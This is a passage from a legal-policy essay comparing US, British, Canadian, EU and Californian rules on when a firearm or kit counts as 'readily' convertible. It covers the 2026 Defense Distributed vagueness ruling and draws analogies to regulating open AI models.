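The trial judge convicted Smith without deciding whether the gun could be readily restored, so the Eighth Circuit sent the case back for a finding. The judge called the question "a matter of judgment" and found that, given the purpose of the NFA, a gun that could be restored in a working day was readily restorable. The Eighth Circuit reviewed only whether substantial evidence supported that finding and affirmed the conviction in a short unsigned opinion.

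Later courts have treated the eight-hour finding as a benchmark, but the decision gives it little support. The appeals judges deferred to a trial judge who had heard one witness, and they did not explain why eight hours is quick. The trial judge also remarked that the gun was obviously designed to shoot when its maker built it. Under the NFA, a weapon designed to shoot automatically is a machine gun whether or not anyone can readily restore it, so the conviction might have stood without the finding.

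In 2006, a Sixth Circuit majority gave a proper argument for allowing several hours. It reasoned that "readily" depends on the kind of object, and above all on its complexity. The judges wrote that a car someone could restore in ten hours for $500 would probably count as readily restored, but a skateboard that needed the same time and money probably wouldn't. A machine gun is a complicated device, so six hours could count as ready even if it would be slow for something simpler.

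Judge Griffin dissented, arguing that it defied common sense to call a four-to-six-hour job quick and easy. The majority replied that this was too abstract because it ignored what was being restored. The burden of proof also favored the government. The case was a civil forfeiture, in which the government tries to take property without convicting anyone. Under the rules that applied, the government had to show only probable cause, and the owner then had to prove that the rifle was not a machine gun.

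The comparison with the car fairly describes how people talk, but it is a worse guide to risk. On the majority's reasoning, the more elaborate an object is, the more work its conversion can take and still count as ready. A leading AI model costs so much to build that almost any cost of removing its safeguards would look small in comparison. But safety depends on whether a criminal can afford that work, and a criminal's budget doesn't grow with the developer's.

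A federal judge in Florida had suggested a stricter approach in *Aguilar-Espinosa* (1999), believing that *Smith* had stretched the idea of ready restoration to its limit or beyond. The judge proposed asking what a reasonably skilled worker, though not an expert, could do with tools such workers commonly have, without the resources of a master machinist with a modern lathe. The Sixth Circuit dismissed this definition because the Florida judge hadn't needed it to decide the case and had based it largely on impression. That criticism is fair as a matter of precedent, but the definition has a practical advantage over the eight factors because it fixes the person and the tools in advance, so a tester knows what to measure.

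### What went wrong for the government in the museum case

The National Rifle Association's museum held about 1,500 guns that could no longer fire. In 1978 the ATF seized seven of its exhibits as unregistered firearms. Most had come from the manufacturer or the US Army, which had disabled them before donating them.

In the government's best demonstration, its expert took about three minutes in open court to fit parts from a working Colt rifle to the museum's disabled Colt prototype, and testified that the result would fire automatically. Judge Gasch was not persuaded. The working parts had come from a rifle in ATF's own museum, and a person trying to convert the prototype was very unlikely to have such a rifle. Anyone who owned a complete working rifle would have no reason to strip it to repair a broken one.

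The other rifles failed on several factors together. The government's expert thought the work on the T-48 would probably take less than four hours, while the museum's side said at least 30. The judge believed the museum's expert. For the T-44-E4, he accepted a figure of more than four hours, compared with eight in *Smith*, but that figure assumed a master gunsmith, a shop with more than $65,000 of equipment and no unforeseen problems. Trying to save the existing barrel might destroy it, and a badly fitted replacement could make the gun blow up and injure the person firing it.

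The two pistols were designed to fire small rockets, and nobody had made the ammunition for years. Judge Gasch counted this against the government. Courts have been inconsistent on this point. As *Catanzaro* recounts, an appeals court held in 1972 that a Japanese mortar from the Second World War was a firearm, even though no evidence showed that anybody had made shells for it since 1945.

The decision also rested on the judge's finding that the disabled rifles were museum pieces, not weapons, and on his doubt that anyone could "restore" to firing an object whose maker had built it not to fire. Later courts have read "restored" more loosely. The Ninth Circuit said the M14 rifles could return to being machine guns because their halves had once belonged to machine guns, and it agreed with the Sixth Circuit that an object can be restored without returning to a condition it was in before. The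 word "restored" therefore protects owners of ordinary AR-15 rifles less dependably than its everyday meaning suggests.

In *Catanzaro*, by contrast, the availability of parts supported a finding of ready conversion. The company that made the shotgun had closed, and a defence witness had asked several gunsmiths for the missing pieces without success. But an ATF officer identified the pieces in a standard reference book, and a colleague learned by asking around that Smith & Wesson had bought the old company's stock. The colleague collected them from Smith & Wesson's factory for less than $15. Judge Blumenfeld thought this was easy enough, which suggests that a part doesn't have to be in stock nearby if sensible inquiries will find it.

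Conversion time is a poor predictor of these results, since the government won a case involving an eight-hour job and lost one involving a three-minute job. It tended to win when ordinary trade sources could supply the tools and parts and the finished gun would work, and to lose when the job required rare parts or an expensive shop, or was likely to ruin the gun. The judge's view of the witnesses also mattered. If Judge Gasch had believed the government's expert about the T-48, he would have been considering a shorter job than the one in *Smith*.

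The M14 decisions also leave unclear whether a conversion must be both quick and easy to count as ready. The Ninth Circuit suggested that either speed or ease might be enough, since dictionaries list them as alternative meanings of "readily", but it didn't have to decide because it thought the rifle met both. ATF's definition joins the terms with "and", which looks more demanding, but the agency also quoted the court's either-or wording with approval when it defended the rule.

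### Do machine-gun cases apply to ordinary guns?

Every case in the table arose under the NFA. Decisions under the GCA, which covers ordinary guns, have involved much less work. Judge Gasch mentioned one in which a batch of starter guns counted as readily convertible because the work took less than 15 minutes. The starter gun that the Supreme Court used as its yardstick took less than an hour to convert, and the Polymer80 kit took 21 minutes.

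Judges have relied on rulings under one Act in cases under the other. Judge Gasch cited that GCA ruling on starter guns in an NFA case, and Judge Blumenfeld relied on precedents from both statutes when he rejected Catanzaro's argument that the wording was too vague. ATF went further in 2022 by taking a definition the Sixth Circuit had written for machine guns and applying it to pistol kits and unfinished frames.

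Asking the same eight questions about a pistol and a machine gun is reasonable for the general meaning of "readily". Congress used the word in both Acts, and nothing suggests that it meant "quickly and easily" in one and something else in the other.

The Sixth Circuit insisted that judges should read "readily restored" in the context of machine guns, not as an abstract phrase, so its reasoning counts against using six hours as a limit for a pistol kit. The Supreme Court's refusal in *VanDerStok* to carry a reading of "frame or receiver" from one Act to the other also counts against it. A prosecutor who relied on *Smith* to show that an eight-hour pistol kit is a firearm would have a weak argument. The GCA decisions described here involve conversion times of about an hour at most, and a regulator looking for a precedent on ordinary products should start from them.

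### How ATF classifies a product

A maker who isn't sure whether a product counts as a firearm can ask ATF before selling it. The maker submits a sample, ATF's technical staff examine it, and the agency replies with a classification letter. The full notice of ATF's rule, *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2022), describes this process as voluntary. People can use it for a single item or a kit, and can ask before they make anything.

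Commenters on the 2022 rule objected in the Federal Register that ATF's letters to companies are neither binding nor public, so a company can't learn much from the answers its competitors received. ATF replied that its definitions and examples let people judge most products for themselves, and that companies could submit any product they were unsure about. ATF has also published open letters to licensed gun businesses about unfinished AR-15 receivers and unfinished pistol frames. These are more useful to outsiders than private letters, but they cover only a few product types.

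An ATF classification can also affect people who never asked for one. The M14 in the Ninth Circuit case belonged to Mark Brown, who had bought it from MK Specialties and tried to sell it to a gun shop in Tucson. The shop's manager asked ATF what the rifle was. ATF's technical branch had already examined other rifles of the same model and classified them as machine guns, so an agent seized Brown's.

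A favourable decision from ATF may not last. When ATF changed its rules in 2022, it let makers keep relying on earlier decisions about complete frames and receivers, but not on those about unfinished ones or kits. A company whose unfinished frame had previously fallen outside the law could no longer assume that it did under the new definition.

This was because the ATF, which had judged only how complete a part is, began also to judge how easily someone can finish it. The agency may now consider any templates, jigs, moulds, tools, instructions or marketing materials that come with the part or that the seller otherwise makes available to the buyer. Marketing doesn't make the work easier, but it can show what the seller expects the buyer to do.

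In an example in the Federal Register, ATF counts an unfinished frame as a frame if it comes with a compatible jig that lets a person finish it efficiently, quickly and easily with common hand tools and instructions from the internet. A factory can still buy similar unfinished pieces, without a jig or template, from a supplier that has no licence. ATF wanted to regulate the home-assembly market without requiring licences and serial numbers from every metalworking firm that supplies a gun manufacturer.

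In the example, the jig counts because the seller supplied it, while the internet instructions count even though they may come from a stranger. ATF seems to take public knowledge into account when it judges any product. If a regulator did the same for AI, a model's classification could change after release because someone other than the developer had published a better removal tool.

### What the 2026 reforms change

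On 29 April 2026, ATF released a large package of proposed and final rules, under an order from President Trump to review firearms regulations. The law firm Wiley summarized most of the main items in *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction* (2026). None of the items Wiley summarized redefines "readily" or proposes to replace the eight factors.

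One item would amend a different part of the 2022 rule, which required gun dealers to keep their sales records for as long as they stayed in business. ATF now proposes a fixed period and has asked the public whether it should be 20 or 30 years.

Tests of this kind may not last. In 2023 ATF adopted criteria for deciding when a pistol with a stabilizing brace, an attachment that supports the shooter's arm, counts as a short-barrelled rifle. Federal courts threw out or blocked that rule, and ATF now proposes to remove the criteria. ATF says it will still have to examine individual guns to decide whether their makers designed them to be fired from the shoulder, which is the judgment the criteria were meant to guide.

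ATF could also withdraw the eight-factor test, since its review of the frame and receiver rule was still open in May 2026. If it did, "readily" would remain in both Acts, because only Congress can remove it. Judges could still use the Sixth Circuit's eight considerations and the decisions that court drew them from.

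## Is the word "readily" too vague to enforce?

In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that ATF's definition of "readily" is too vague to enforce. Earlier judges had mostly accepted the word, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution allows it. The Texas ruling is narrow, but part of its reasoning could apply to any law that makes criminal penalties depend on how easily someone can change a product.

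### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The US Constitution forbids the government to take anyone's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts read this to require that laws, especially criminal laws, be reasonably clear, and they hold laws that aren't "void for vagueness". A law can be too vague because it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or because it gives police and officials so little guidance that they choose for themselves whom to punish. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down a vagrancy ordinance on both grounds. The ordinance made it a crime, among other things, to wander from place to place without a lawful purpose, which could describe almost anyone out for a walk.

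A law isn't void just because some cases are hard. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision about crimes that carry a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to apply it to an imagined typical version of each crime. The Court added that it did not generally doubt laws that apply a standard of degree, such as "substantial risk", to what a person actually did. This helps defenders of "readily", since an ATF examiner applies the word to a real object.

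*Johnson* also helps the challengers. The Court rejected the idea that a vague law survives just because some conduct plainly falls under it. ATF won *VanDerStok* by pointing to one kit that was very easy to assemble, but after *Johnson*, a clear example like that doesn't fully answer a vagueness challenge.

The Constitution requires some laws to be clearer than others. In 1982, the Supreme Court upheld an ordinance in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The justices said that courts should tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, partly because a business can ask the regulator what a rule means. Courts should also tolerate more when the penalties are civil or when the law punishes only people who knew what they were doing, and less when a law threatens a constitutional right. Most of the disagreement about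 "readily" is over which of these descriptions fit the regulation of open models.

### What Judge O'Connor decided

*Defense Distributed v. Blanche* is the *VanDerStok* case under a new name. After the Supreme Court upheld ATF's authority to issue the 2022 rule, the case went back to Chief Judge Reed O'Connor in Fort Worth, who had thrown the rule out in 2023. Two of the challengers continued the case. One was the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The other was Defense Distributed, which had sold receivers that were 80 percent complete and a kit for finishing them, according to Columbia Gorge News. In their 2025 brief, *DD's Reply ISO MPI*, the challengers pointed out that the Supreme Court had not mentioned the Due Process Clause. The government agreed that the constitutional questions were still open.

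Judge O'Connor issued his 29-page opinion on 17 August 2026. *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional*, by Josh C on a firearms news site, gives the fullest account of it. The judge objected that ATF can add to its eight factors at any time and that there is no threshold for weighing them. In his view, applying them comes down to "guesswork and intuition".

O'Connor also objected to how the rule distinguishes raw material from an unfinished part. An object is unregulated until it is "clearly identifiable" as part of a weapon, which he complained happens "at some unknown point" between a block of metal and a finished gun. According to Crump (2026), in *Federal Judge Rules ATF Frame-and-Receiver Rule Unconstitutional in Defense Distributed Case*, the third problem was that ATF may also consider the jigs, templates, instructions and marketing that go with a part.

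The complaint about the factors is strong for products in the middle of the range. Courts have counted an eight-hour conversion as ready but not a three-minute one. Each result can be explained on its own, but a company lawyer would struggle to say confidently whether a kit that takes two hours to convert would count.

That argument would also seem to undermine the Gun Control Act, though, which says only "readily" and gives no factors. A reader learns more from ATF's list than from the bare word, so if the list is void for vagueness, it is hard to see why the word alone would be any clearer. O'Connor's order leaves the statute alone and blocks only two provisions of the regulation.

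The best answer is probably that the two texts apply the word to different things. The Act applies it to converting a *weapon*, which is already a recognisable object. ATF's provision on frames applies it to what the judge called "a hunk of metal or plastic", and the maker has to work out when the hunk has become a part before judging how easy it is to finish. That makes the "clearly identifiable" objection stronger than the one about eight factors, which got more attention. The "clearly identifiable" objection is weaker for kits, since the Supreme Court has said they can be weapons. The objection about jigs and marketing looks weakest as a matter of fair notice, because a seller knows what it puts in the box and says in its advertisements.

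The Supreme Court has also said that someone whose conduct a law clearly covers can't challenge it for being vague about other people. If Defense Distributed's kit is as quick to finish as Polymer80's, the company had fair notice from March 2025 at the latest, even if firms with harder kits did not. An appeal court could reverse O'Connor on this ground without deciding whether the factors are clear enough in general.

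### How far the ruling reaches

O'Connor's injunction permanently bars ATF from enforcing the two provisions against Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation or the foundation's current and future members. It covers four Defense Distributed products: the company's unfinished M1911 pistol frames, its G80 Build Kit, an unfinished receiver and a grip module. The rule still applies to everyone else. Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun*, calls the decision considerably narrower than some reports suggested and adds that it did not legalise 3D-printed guns.

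The government also won part of the case, as O'Connor rejected three claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. According to Crump, O'Connor found that ATF had adequately explained why it changed its approach to unfinished parts. An agency can therefore have good reasons and legal authority to adopt a new test and still write it too vaguely.

President Trump's Justice Department had defended the rule in court even though it came from the Biden administration. Six days after the ruling, the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates' trust* (2026) reported that the administration was still weighing an appeal. Public reporting since then doesn't settle whether it filed one. In September, CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026) cited sources who said the president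 had told the department not to appeal a different gun ruling. That ruling is easy to confuse with this one, but it concerned so-called gangster weapons, not unfinished frames.

ATF's continuing legal review of the rule might make the question moot. In April 2026 the government asked for a 90-day pause in the litigation because it planned to revise the rule, according to AmmoLand's *ATF to Keep Biden Era Frames and Receivers Rule in Place* (2026).

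### The case for the word

In 2022, ATF cited decisions such as *Catanzaro* to show that "readily" isn't vague. Those decisions are less consistent than the agency claimed, because the times involved vary widely and some judges expressed doubts about the longest ones. But they do show that judges can apply the word to a particular gun, with experts on both sides, and give reasons, which is some evidence that the rulings aren't pure guesswork. They are weaker evidence of fair notice, because the owner learns the answer at the trial.

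One appeals court did find similar wording too vague. In *Peoples Rights Organization v. City of Columbus* (1998), the Sixth Circuit considered an Ohio city's assault weapons ban, which also covered combinations of parts from which an assault weapon "may be readily assembled", and held that wording unconstitutionally vague. The ordinance carried criminal penalties and didn't require an owner to know that the parts could make a banned gun, so it could punish people who were acting in good faith.

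Eight years later the same court adopted the list of considerations that became ATF's eight factors and used it to take away an M14 rifle. The word was nearly the same in both cases, but the consequences of misjudging it were very different, which makes the decisions easier to reconcile than they look. The rifle case was a civil forfeiture over one identified object, so the owner risked losing the rifle but not going to prison. In Columbus, someone with a few lawful guns and a box of spare parts could have committed a crime without suspecting it.

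Justice Sotomayor, who joined the majority in *VanDerStok*, wrote separately to answer the worry that companies can't tell what the law covers. She noted that the gun trade had complied with the GCA for decades with little apparent confusion, and that a maker who is unsure about a product can ask ATF to classify it. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Hoffman Estates*, that businesses may be able to clarify a rule by asking their regulator.

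Her point works well for a company with a product line and a lawyer, but less well for a hobbyist with a half-finished frame. It also answers only half of the vagueness doctrine. Asking the agency for a decision gives the maker notice, but if the agency has no fixed standard, the decision is no less arbitrary.

### What the seller has to know

A criminal law can be unclear in borderline cases and still be fair if it punishes only people who knew they were breaking the law. Justice Kavanaugh discussed this point in his concurrence in *VanDerStok*. For most of the duties at issue, including those on licences, records and serial numbers, the GCA punishes only someone who acts "willfully", so prosecutors must prove the person knew the conduct was unlawful. They don't have to prove that the person knew which section of the Act the conduct violated. A seller who honestly believed a kit fell outside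 the law has a defence.

The requirement to run background checks is different, because the GCA punishes anyone who "knowingly" violates it. That usually means knowing the facts, not necessarily the law. A seller who knew what was in a kit but sincerely believed it wasn't a firearm could therefore commit a crime by selling it without a check. Kavanaugh noted that the government said at oral argument it would probably not charge such a seller, and he added that a seller who was charged might be able to argue a lack of fair notice.

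The leading case on knowledge of the facts is *Staples v. United States* (1994). ATF agents had found an AR-15 rifle in Harold Staples's home that somebody had altered so that it could fire automatically. Staples said that it had never done so for him and that he hadn't known it could. The trial judge told the jury that it didn't matter whether he knew. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove a defendant knew about the features that made the weapon a machine gun. Justice Thomas, who later dissented in *VanDerStok*, reasoned for the Court that millions of people lawfully own guns, and that Congress was unlikely to have wanted to imprison owners who didn't know theirs could fire automatically.

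*Staples* protects an owner who doesn't know what a gun can do. It does much less for a seller who knows that a beginner can finish a kit in two hours with a drill but doesn't know whether two hours counts as "readily". Only a requirement like "willfully" covers this kind of ignorance, but it is harder for prosecutors to prove and gives sellers a reason not to ask too many questions. An official letter solves part of that problem, because a company that keeps selling after ATF has told it that its kit is a firearm can hardly claim not to have known.

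State-of-mind requirements also do little to prevent arbitrary enforcement outside the criminal courts. An agency with an open-ended test can still single out one company's product but not its rival's, and the company may have to stop selling it without ever facing a criminal charge.

### The Second Amendment half

O'Connor also held that the rule violates the Second Amendment. Under the Supreme Court's 2022 *Bruen* decision, if the amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must show that its rule fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. O'Connor found that the text covers making and repairing one's own firearms. The government cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder, but the judge thought those laws were meant to prevent accidents rather than trace guns, and described making guns at home as common in early America.

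The Fifth Circuit, which would hear any appeal, has since moved somewhat in his direction. In *United States v. Deare* (November 2026), a panel held that the Second Amendment's text also covers the sale of firearms. It sent a challenge to the federal licensing requirement back to the trial court without deciding whether history supports that requirement.

The Second Amendment doesn't protect publishing a language model, so an AI regulator wouldn't need to find a colonial precedent for its rules. The vagueness holding could still carry over to AI, because the Due Process Clause applies to federal rules on any subject.

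However, the two holdings aren't entirely independent. Courts demand more clarity from a law that threatens a constitutional right, and *SCOTUS Statutory Ruling Not the Final Word on Biden-Era "Frame or Receiver" Rule* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm (NRA-ILA), objects to the rule's vagueness on the ground that it endangers gun rights. The same eight factors might be clear enough for a rule about ordinary industrial goods. How strictly a court judged a rule on model weights would therefore depend partly on whether it considered publishing them protected speech.

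### Drafting a clearer rule

Numerical limits are the surest way to address O'Connor's main complaint. A law could cover a product if a person with specified training and tools can convert it within a specified time and budget. This would add time and budget limits to the Florida judge's idea in *Aguilar-Espinosa* of specifying the person and the tools. The drawback is that makers will design products to fall just outside the limits, such as a kit that takes two hours and ten minutes to convert when the limit is two hours. The Constitution doesn't require numbers, so a drafter could reasonably use numerical limits to settle most cases and keep a looser standard for products designed to evade them.

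A safe harbour is a provision that specifies what people can do to be certain of avoiding a penalty. ATF tried to write something like one for raw material, but its scope depended on the phrase "clearly identifiable", which is also vague. In an AI law, the safe harbour could be a specified test. A developer that ran the test before release and got the required result would face no penalty if someone else later published a cheaper way to remove the safeguards.

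Sotomayor's answer would be more convincing if makers could rely on advance rulings more than they can on ATF's letters, which are private and non-binding. Courts don't have to follow those letters either. Reason's *Big Loss for Biden's Crusade Against 'Ghost Guns'* quotes O'Connor's 2023 opinion, in which he wrote that the agency's past practice does not determine what an unambiguous statute means. A legislature could fix most of these problems by giving the agency a deadline, requiring it to publish its rulings with trade secrets removed, and letting the applicant rely on a ruling until the agency withdraws it for future sales.

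Penalties can also escalate. A first violation might bring an order to stop or a fine, with prosecution only for those who continue after the agency warns them. Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules, and the warning gives anyone who later faces prison the notice that the statute's wording didn't. This works well for a company that sells kits continuously and can stop, but badly for a developer that can't take back a model after publishing it. Developers of open-weight models would therefore have to rely mostly on getting an answer from the agency before release.

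## How do other jurisdictions define a convertible firearm?

ATF's eight factors don't specify how much skill or what tools the person converting the firearm is assumed to have. Laws elsewhere are more specific. Britain specifies the skill and tools, the European Union prescribes how manufacturers must build the product, and California names a particular gun part. Canada's statute, by contrast, didn't mention conversion, but the country's highest court interpreted it to include a conversion test.

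### Britain: household tools and no special skill

Britain's *Firearms Act 1982* applies the controls on real guns to an imitation gun that is "readily convertible" into one. Unlike the American statutes, it defines the phrase. An imitation counts if someone can convert it without special skill in constructing or adapting firearms, using only tools that people commonly use for building and maintenance in their own homes. The object must also look like a real firearm, as the minister Peter Lloyd explained to Parliament. This requirement limits which objects the Act covers, somewhat as the word "weapon" does in the Gun Control Act.

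The definition includes neither time nor cost. A conversion that takes a beginner three weekends with ordinary tools therefore seems to count, while one that takes ten minutes on an industrial machine doesn't. The skill condition excludes only conversions that need special skill with firearms. A conversion that a professional metalworker could do without ever having worked on a gun would still meet it, so the condition on tools has to exclude most of the difficult conversions.

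In 2025 police applied the definition to a whole class of products, top-venting blank firers. These are replica pistols with a fully blocked barrel, which fire only blanks and release the gas through the top. Adults can buy them without a licence unless they are readily convertible. Sellers supply them with at least half the visible surface in a bright colour, and criminals paint them black, according to the National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates organised crime. The NCA and police tested blank firers and found that models from four Turkish makers were readily convertible. The Metropolitan Police named the makers as Retay, Ekol, Ceonic and Blow.

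Owners had from 3 to 28 February 2025 to hand these guns in without being prosecuted for possession. Anyone who kept one after that risked up to ten years in prison. Owners surrendered 2,962 guns, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council announcement *Nearly 3,000 top-venting blank firers handed during national gun amnesty* (2025).

Lancashire Police (2025) pointed out that Parliament had not changed the law. The National Police Chiefs' Council notice *Amnesty to be held for blank firing guns popular with organised criminals* (2025) called the guns "soon to be outlawed" in one sentence and "now illegal to possess" in the next. The confusion is understandable. If household tools could always convert these guns, the Act's wording had never exempted them, but their owners had little reason to know that until somebody tested the guns.

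The same thing happened a year later with five models from the Italian company Bruni. The National Crime Agency (NCA) reported that people could convert them with common DIY tools and no specialist skills, which is the statutory definition in plainer words. The NPCC's *More than 1,300 firearms handed in during national amnesty* (2026) records that owners handed in 1,374 of them in February 2026. The Home Office's notice on the Bruni guns, *Top Venting Blank Firing Firearms*, cites an NCA assessment that criminals now use converted blank firers more than guns that were originally lethal.

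Still, the law is less settled than the police announcements suggested. In December 2025 the Forensic Science Regulator told firearms examiners, in *Regulator's notification 04-2025* (2025), to state in their reports that there was no case law or guidance on what "readily convertible" means. Parliament had passed the definition 43 years earlier. Examiners can write only that a court *may* decide that the gun qualifies. The appeal courts also haven't settled whether such a gun only requires a certificate or can also be a "prohibited weapon", a stricter category.

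The Regulator also told examiners to record every step they took, including the time, the tools, any extra parts and any skills that might be specialist, which are four of ATF's eight factors. The British definition doesn't mention time, but a court will now hear about it, and a judge or jury may find it hard to ignore.

### Canada: what "capable" means

Canada's Criminal Code prohibited any firearm "capable of firing bullets in rapid succession" with one press of the trigger. Bernhard Hasselwander owned an Uzi that was built to fire one shot at a time but could easily be converted to fire automatically. An Ontario judge classed it as a prohibited weapon and ordered its forfeiture. Ontario's Court of Appeal sided with Hasselwander, but the Supreme Court of Canada restored the forfeiture order by three votes to two in *R. v. Hasselwander* (1993).

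Justice Cory, writing for the majority, reasoned that "capable" could mean either immediately capable or readily capable, and that the choice depended on the purpose of the ban. If only immediate capability counted, an owner could avoid the ban by removing a part from an automatic weapon. The majority therefore held that a gun is prohibited if someone can convert it to automatic fire "in a relatively short period of time with relative ease".

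The example of the missing part is a good argument about guns that used to be automatic, but a weaker one about Hasselwander's, which left the factory as a semi-automatic. Justice Major and Chief Justice Lamer dissented and would have upheld the ruling in his favour. An owner in Hasselwander's position can fairly object that "capable" normally describes what a thing can do now, and that the Code gave no indication that relative ease of conversion mattered. Justice Thomas later made a similar complaint about frames in *VanDerStok*.

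Canada also revised the definition. The new text covers a weapon designed and manufactured to be capable of automatic fire, "whether or not" someone has since altered it to fire single shots. For those guns, ease of conversion no longer matters, because they are covered based on how they were originally made. A gun made as a semi-automatic, like Hasselwander's, seems to fall under the new text only if it is "capable of" automatic fire, so the Court's test would still apply.

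Later disputes depended on expert evidence, much as they do in the United States. In the Canadian International Trade Tribunal's *Appel no AP-94-172* (1996), Martin Lechasseur tried to import a submachine gun that was no longer automatic. An expert gave evidence that someone could quickly and easily make it automatic again. The government's lawyer argued that the tribunal couldn't prefer Lechasseur's opinion to the expert's, since Lechasseur had never repaired a gun. A majority accepted the expert's evidence, and the gun stayed out of the country.

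In a more recent case, a trial judge used similar considerations to decide whether a gun was a firearm at all. Police had found a handgun in a driver's bag and sent it for testing without its magazine. According to *Handgun still an operable 'firearm'*, from the podcast Legal Issues In Policing, the trial judge held that it wasn't a firearm because making it work required special expertise, considerable time and a part that wasn't readily available. The appeal court disagreed, finding that the gun could fire once loaded. The Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in *R. v. Donawa* (2025) that the acquittals were a mistake.

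### The European Union: a specification for the product

European law exempts blank-firing and signalling devices from firearms controls as long as nobody can convert them to fire a bullet. The European Commission (2019) explained that governments should treat convertible devices as firearms. Read literally, this rule would exempt few devices, because a determined enough machinist can convert almost anything. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Directive (EU) 2019/69* (2019) makes the rule usable by specifying the features a device must have to be exempt.

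Many of the requirements concern the barrel. A short device must have permanent barriers along the barrel's full length, and a longer one along at least a third of it, with no more than one centimetre free at the muzzle. In a device that fires only blanks, the barriers must have a hardness of at least 700 on the Vickers scale, a standard measure of how well a material resists denting. For devices that also release irritants or other substances, the minimum is 610. Removing the barrel must destroy the device, and the device's essential components must not work in a real gun. A laboratory can check some of these requirements with a ruler and a hardness tester, without attempting a conversion.

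The EU directive's design specification also includes an open-ended conversion test, which is roughly the British test. Nobody must be able to modify the device "through the use of ordinary tools" so that it fires a bullet or becomes convertible. The directive doesn't define ordinary tools or mention skill. A maker can satisfy every measurement in the specification and still fail this test.

The directive doesn't expressly require makers to prove that they comply with such a specification before they sell anything. It requires member states to ensure that devices are checked, which may be done by model, individually or both, and to share the results with each other on request. National rules can go further. According to the marketplace site Gunfinder, Germany used to let people buy alarm weapons without a permit only if the weapons carried the test mark of the PTB, the national measurement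 institute. It now also accepts devices that comply with another member state's rules under the directive.

That makes the quality of other countries' checks important. Countries have also put the directive into national law at different speeds. The deadline was January 2020, and Ireland made its regulations, the Irish Statute Book's *European Communities (Alarm and Signal Weapons) (Technical Specifications) Regulations 2022* (2022), more than two years late.

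### California: one part and one add-on

California's target is a working pistol that becomes a machine gun when someone attaches a small device, often called a switch. Assembly Bill 1127, which became law in October 2025, calls the device a "pistol converter". The California Legislature's *AB 1127* analysis defines a "machinegun-convertible pistol" as a semi-automatic pistol that meets these conditions:

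- it has a cruciform (cross-shaped) trigger bar
- someone can readily convert it into a machine gun by hand or with common household tools
- attaching a pistol converter is the only change needed

A separate state regulation defines the household tools. The trigger bar makes the definition specific but also broad in its effects. Nearly every Glock and Glock-style pistol on the market has one, according to the Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group that is suing over the law. California's legislators knowingly did to some of the country's most popular handguns what Justice Thomas feared would happen to the AR-15.

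California legislators softened AB 1127 with exemptions. Since 1 July 2026, licensed dealers may not sell pistols that a switch can convert into machine guns, but people may keep the ones they have. Dealers can still sell stock they received before 2026, and private owners can sell to each other through a dealer. Sales to the police are also exempt, according to Everytown's *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California*. Everytown, a gun-control group that supports the law, adds that makers can return to the market if they redesign their pistols to prevent switches from working and to meet California's other rules.

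An earlier version of the bill would also have expanded gun companies' existing duty to use "reasonable controls." According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127 (Gabriel)* (July 2025), the duty would have included measures to prevent people from installing converters. Such a duty is vaguer than the sales ban, but it could cover designs that the ban misses.

Gun owners and gun-rights groups sued in October 2025. That case, Firearms Policy Coalition's *Jaymes v. Bonta*, ended in April 2026 when both sides asked the court to dismiss it. The dispute moved to an existing lawsuit, *Renna v. Bonta*, where the challengers asked on 5 August for an injunction, according to HuntingLife's *SAF Files Motion for Preliminary Injunction in CA Glock Ban Lawsuit* (2026).

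The US Justice Department filed its own suit on the day the ban took effect, but Judge Monica Ramirez Almadani refused to block the law immediately. In her order, quoted in Edwards's *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion* (2026), she accepted that the department may have a valid claim that the law unlawfully restricts access to these pistols. But the department was suing under a statute about patterns of misconduct by law enforcement, an approach she found "not obviously sound". She also took into account that the exemptions left people several ways to get the pistols while the case went on. In early September, the department's request for a longer-lasting injunction and California's request to dismiss the case were both awaiting a hearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State Of California* (2026).

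Courts have split over similar laws in other states. Maryland's law stayed in force, according to CBS News' *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect*, but Judge Kari Dooley blocked Connecticut's on 30 September 2026. *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho* (Hutchison, 2026) quotes her objection that the state couldn't explain why a pistol made that day needed no regulation while an identical one made 24 hours later did. The same objection could be raised against California's exemption for old stock.

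All of these suits rely mainly on the right to bear arms. The challengers' central complaint is that the definition covers a gun they are entitled to buy, whereas Judge O'Connor found ATF's rule vague.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What it settles in advance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ATF's eight factors | Which considerations count | Their weights and any limits |
| Britain | The skill and the kind of tools | What people commonly use at home |
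| Canada | Nothing in figures | How short and how easy |
| European Union | Hardness, barriers and construction | What counts as an ordinary tool |
| California | The gun part, the add-on and the tools | What "readily" adds |

The European figures are the easiest for a manufacturer to work with, since an engineer can design to a hardness of 700 on the Vickers scale but not to a phrase like "relative ease". California's rule is the easiest for a shop, because a dealer can rule out any pistol without the trigger bar and skip the harder parts of the definition. Examiners had no agreed method for applying Britain's rule, even though it looks precise. The published list of makers and models helped British owners because anyone could check a gun against it.

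However, people can design around an exact rule. If someone invented a switch for a pistol with a different trigger bar, California's definition wouldn't cover that pistol until the legislature amended it. The British definition would cover a new method of conversion immediately, as long as the method needed only household tools and no special skill. The EU combines the two approaches, which gives makers most of the certainty of a specification and still covers a device that meets the specification but turns out to be easy to convert.

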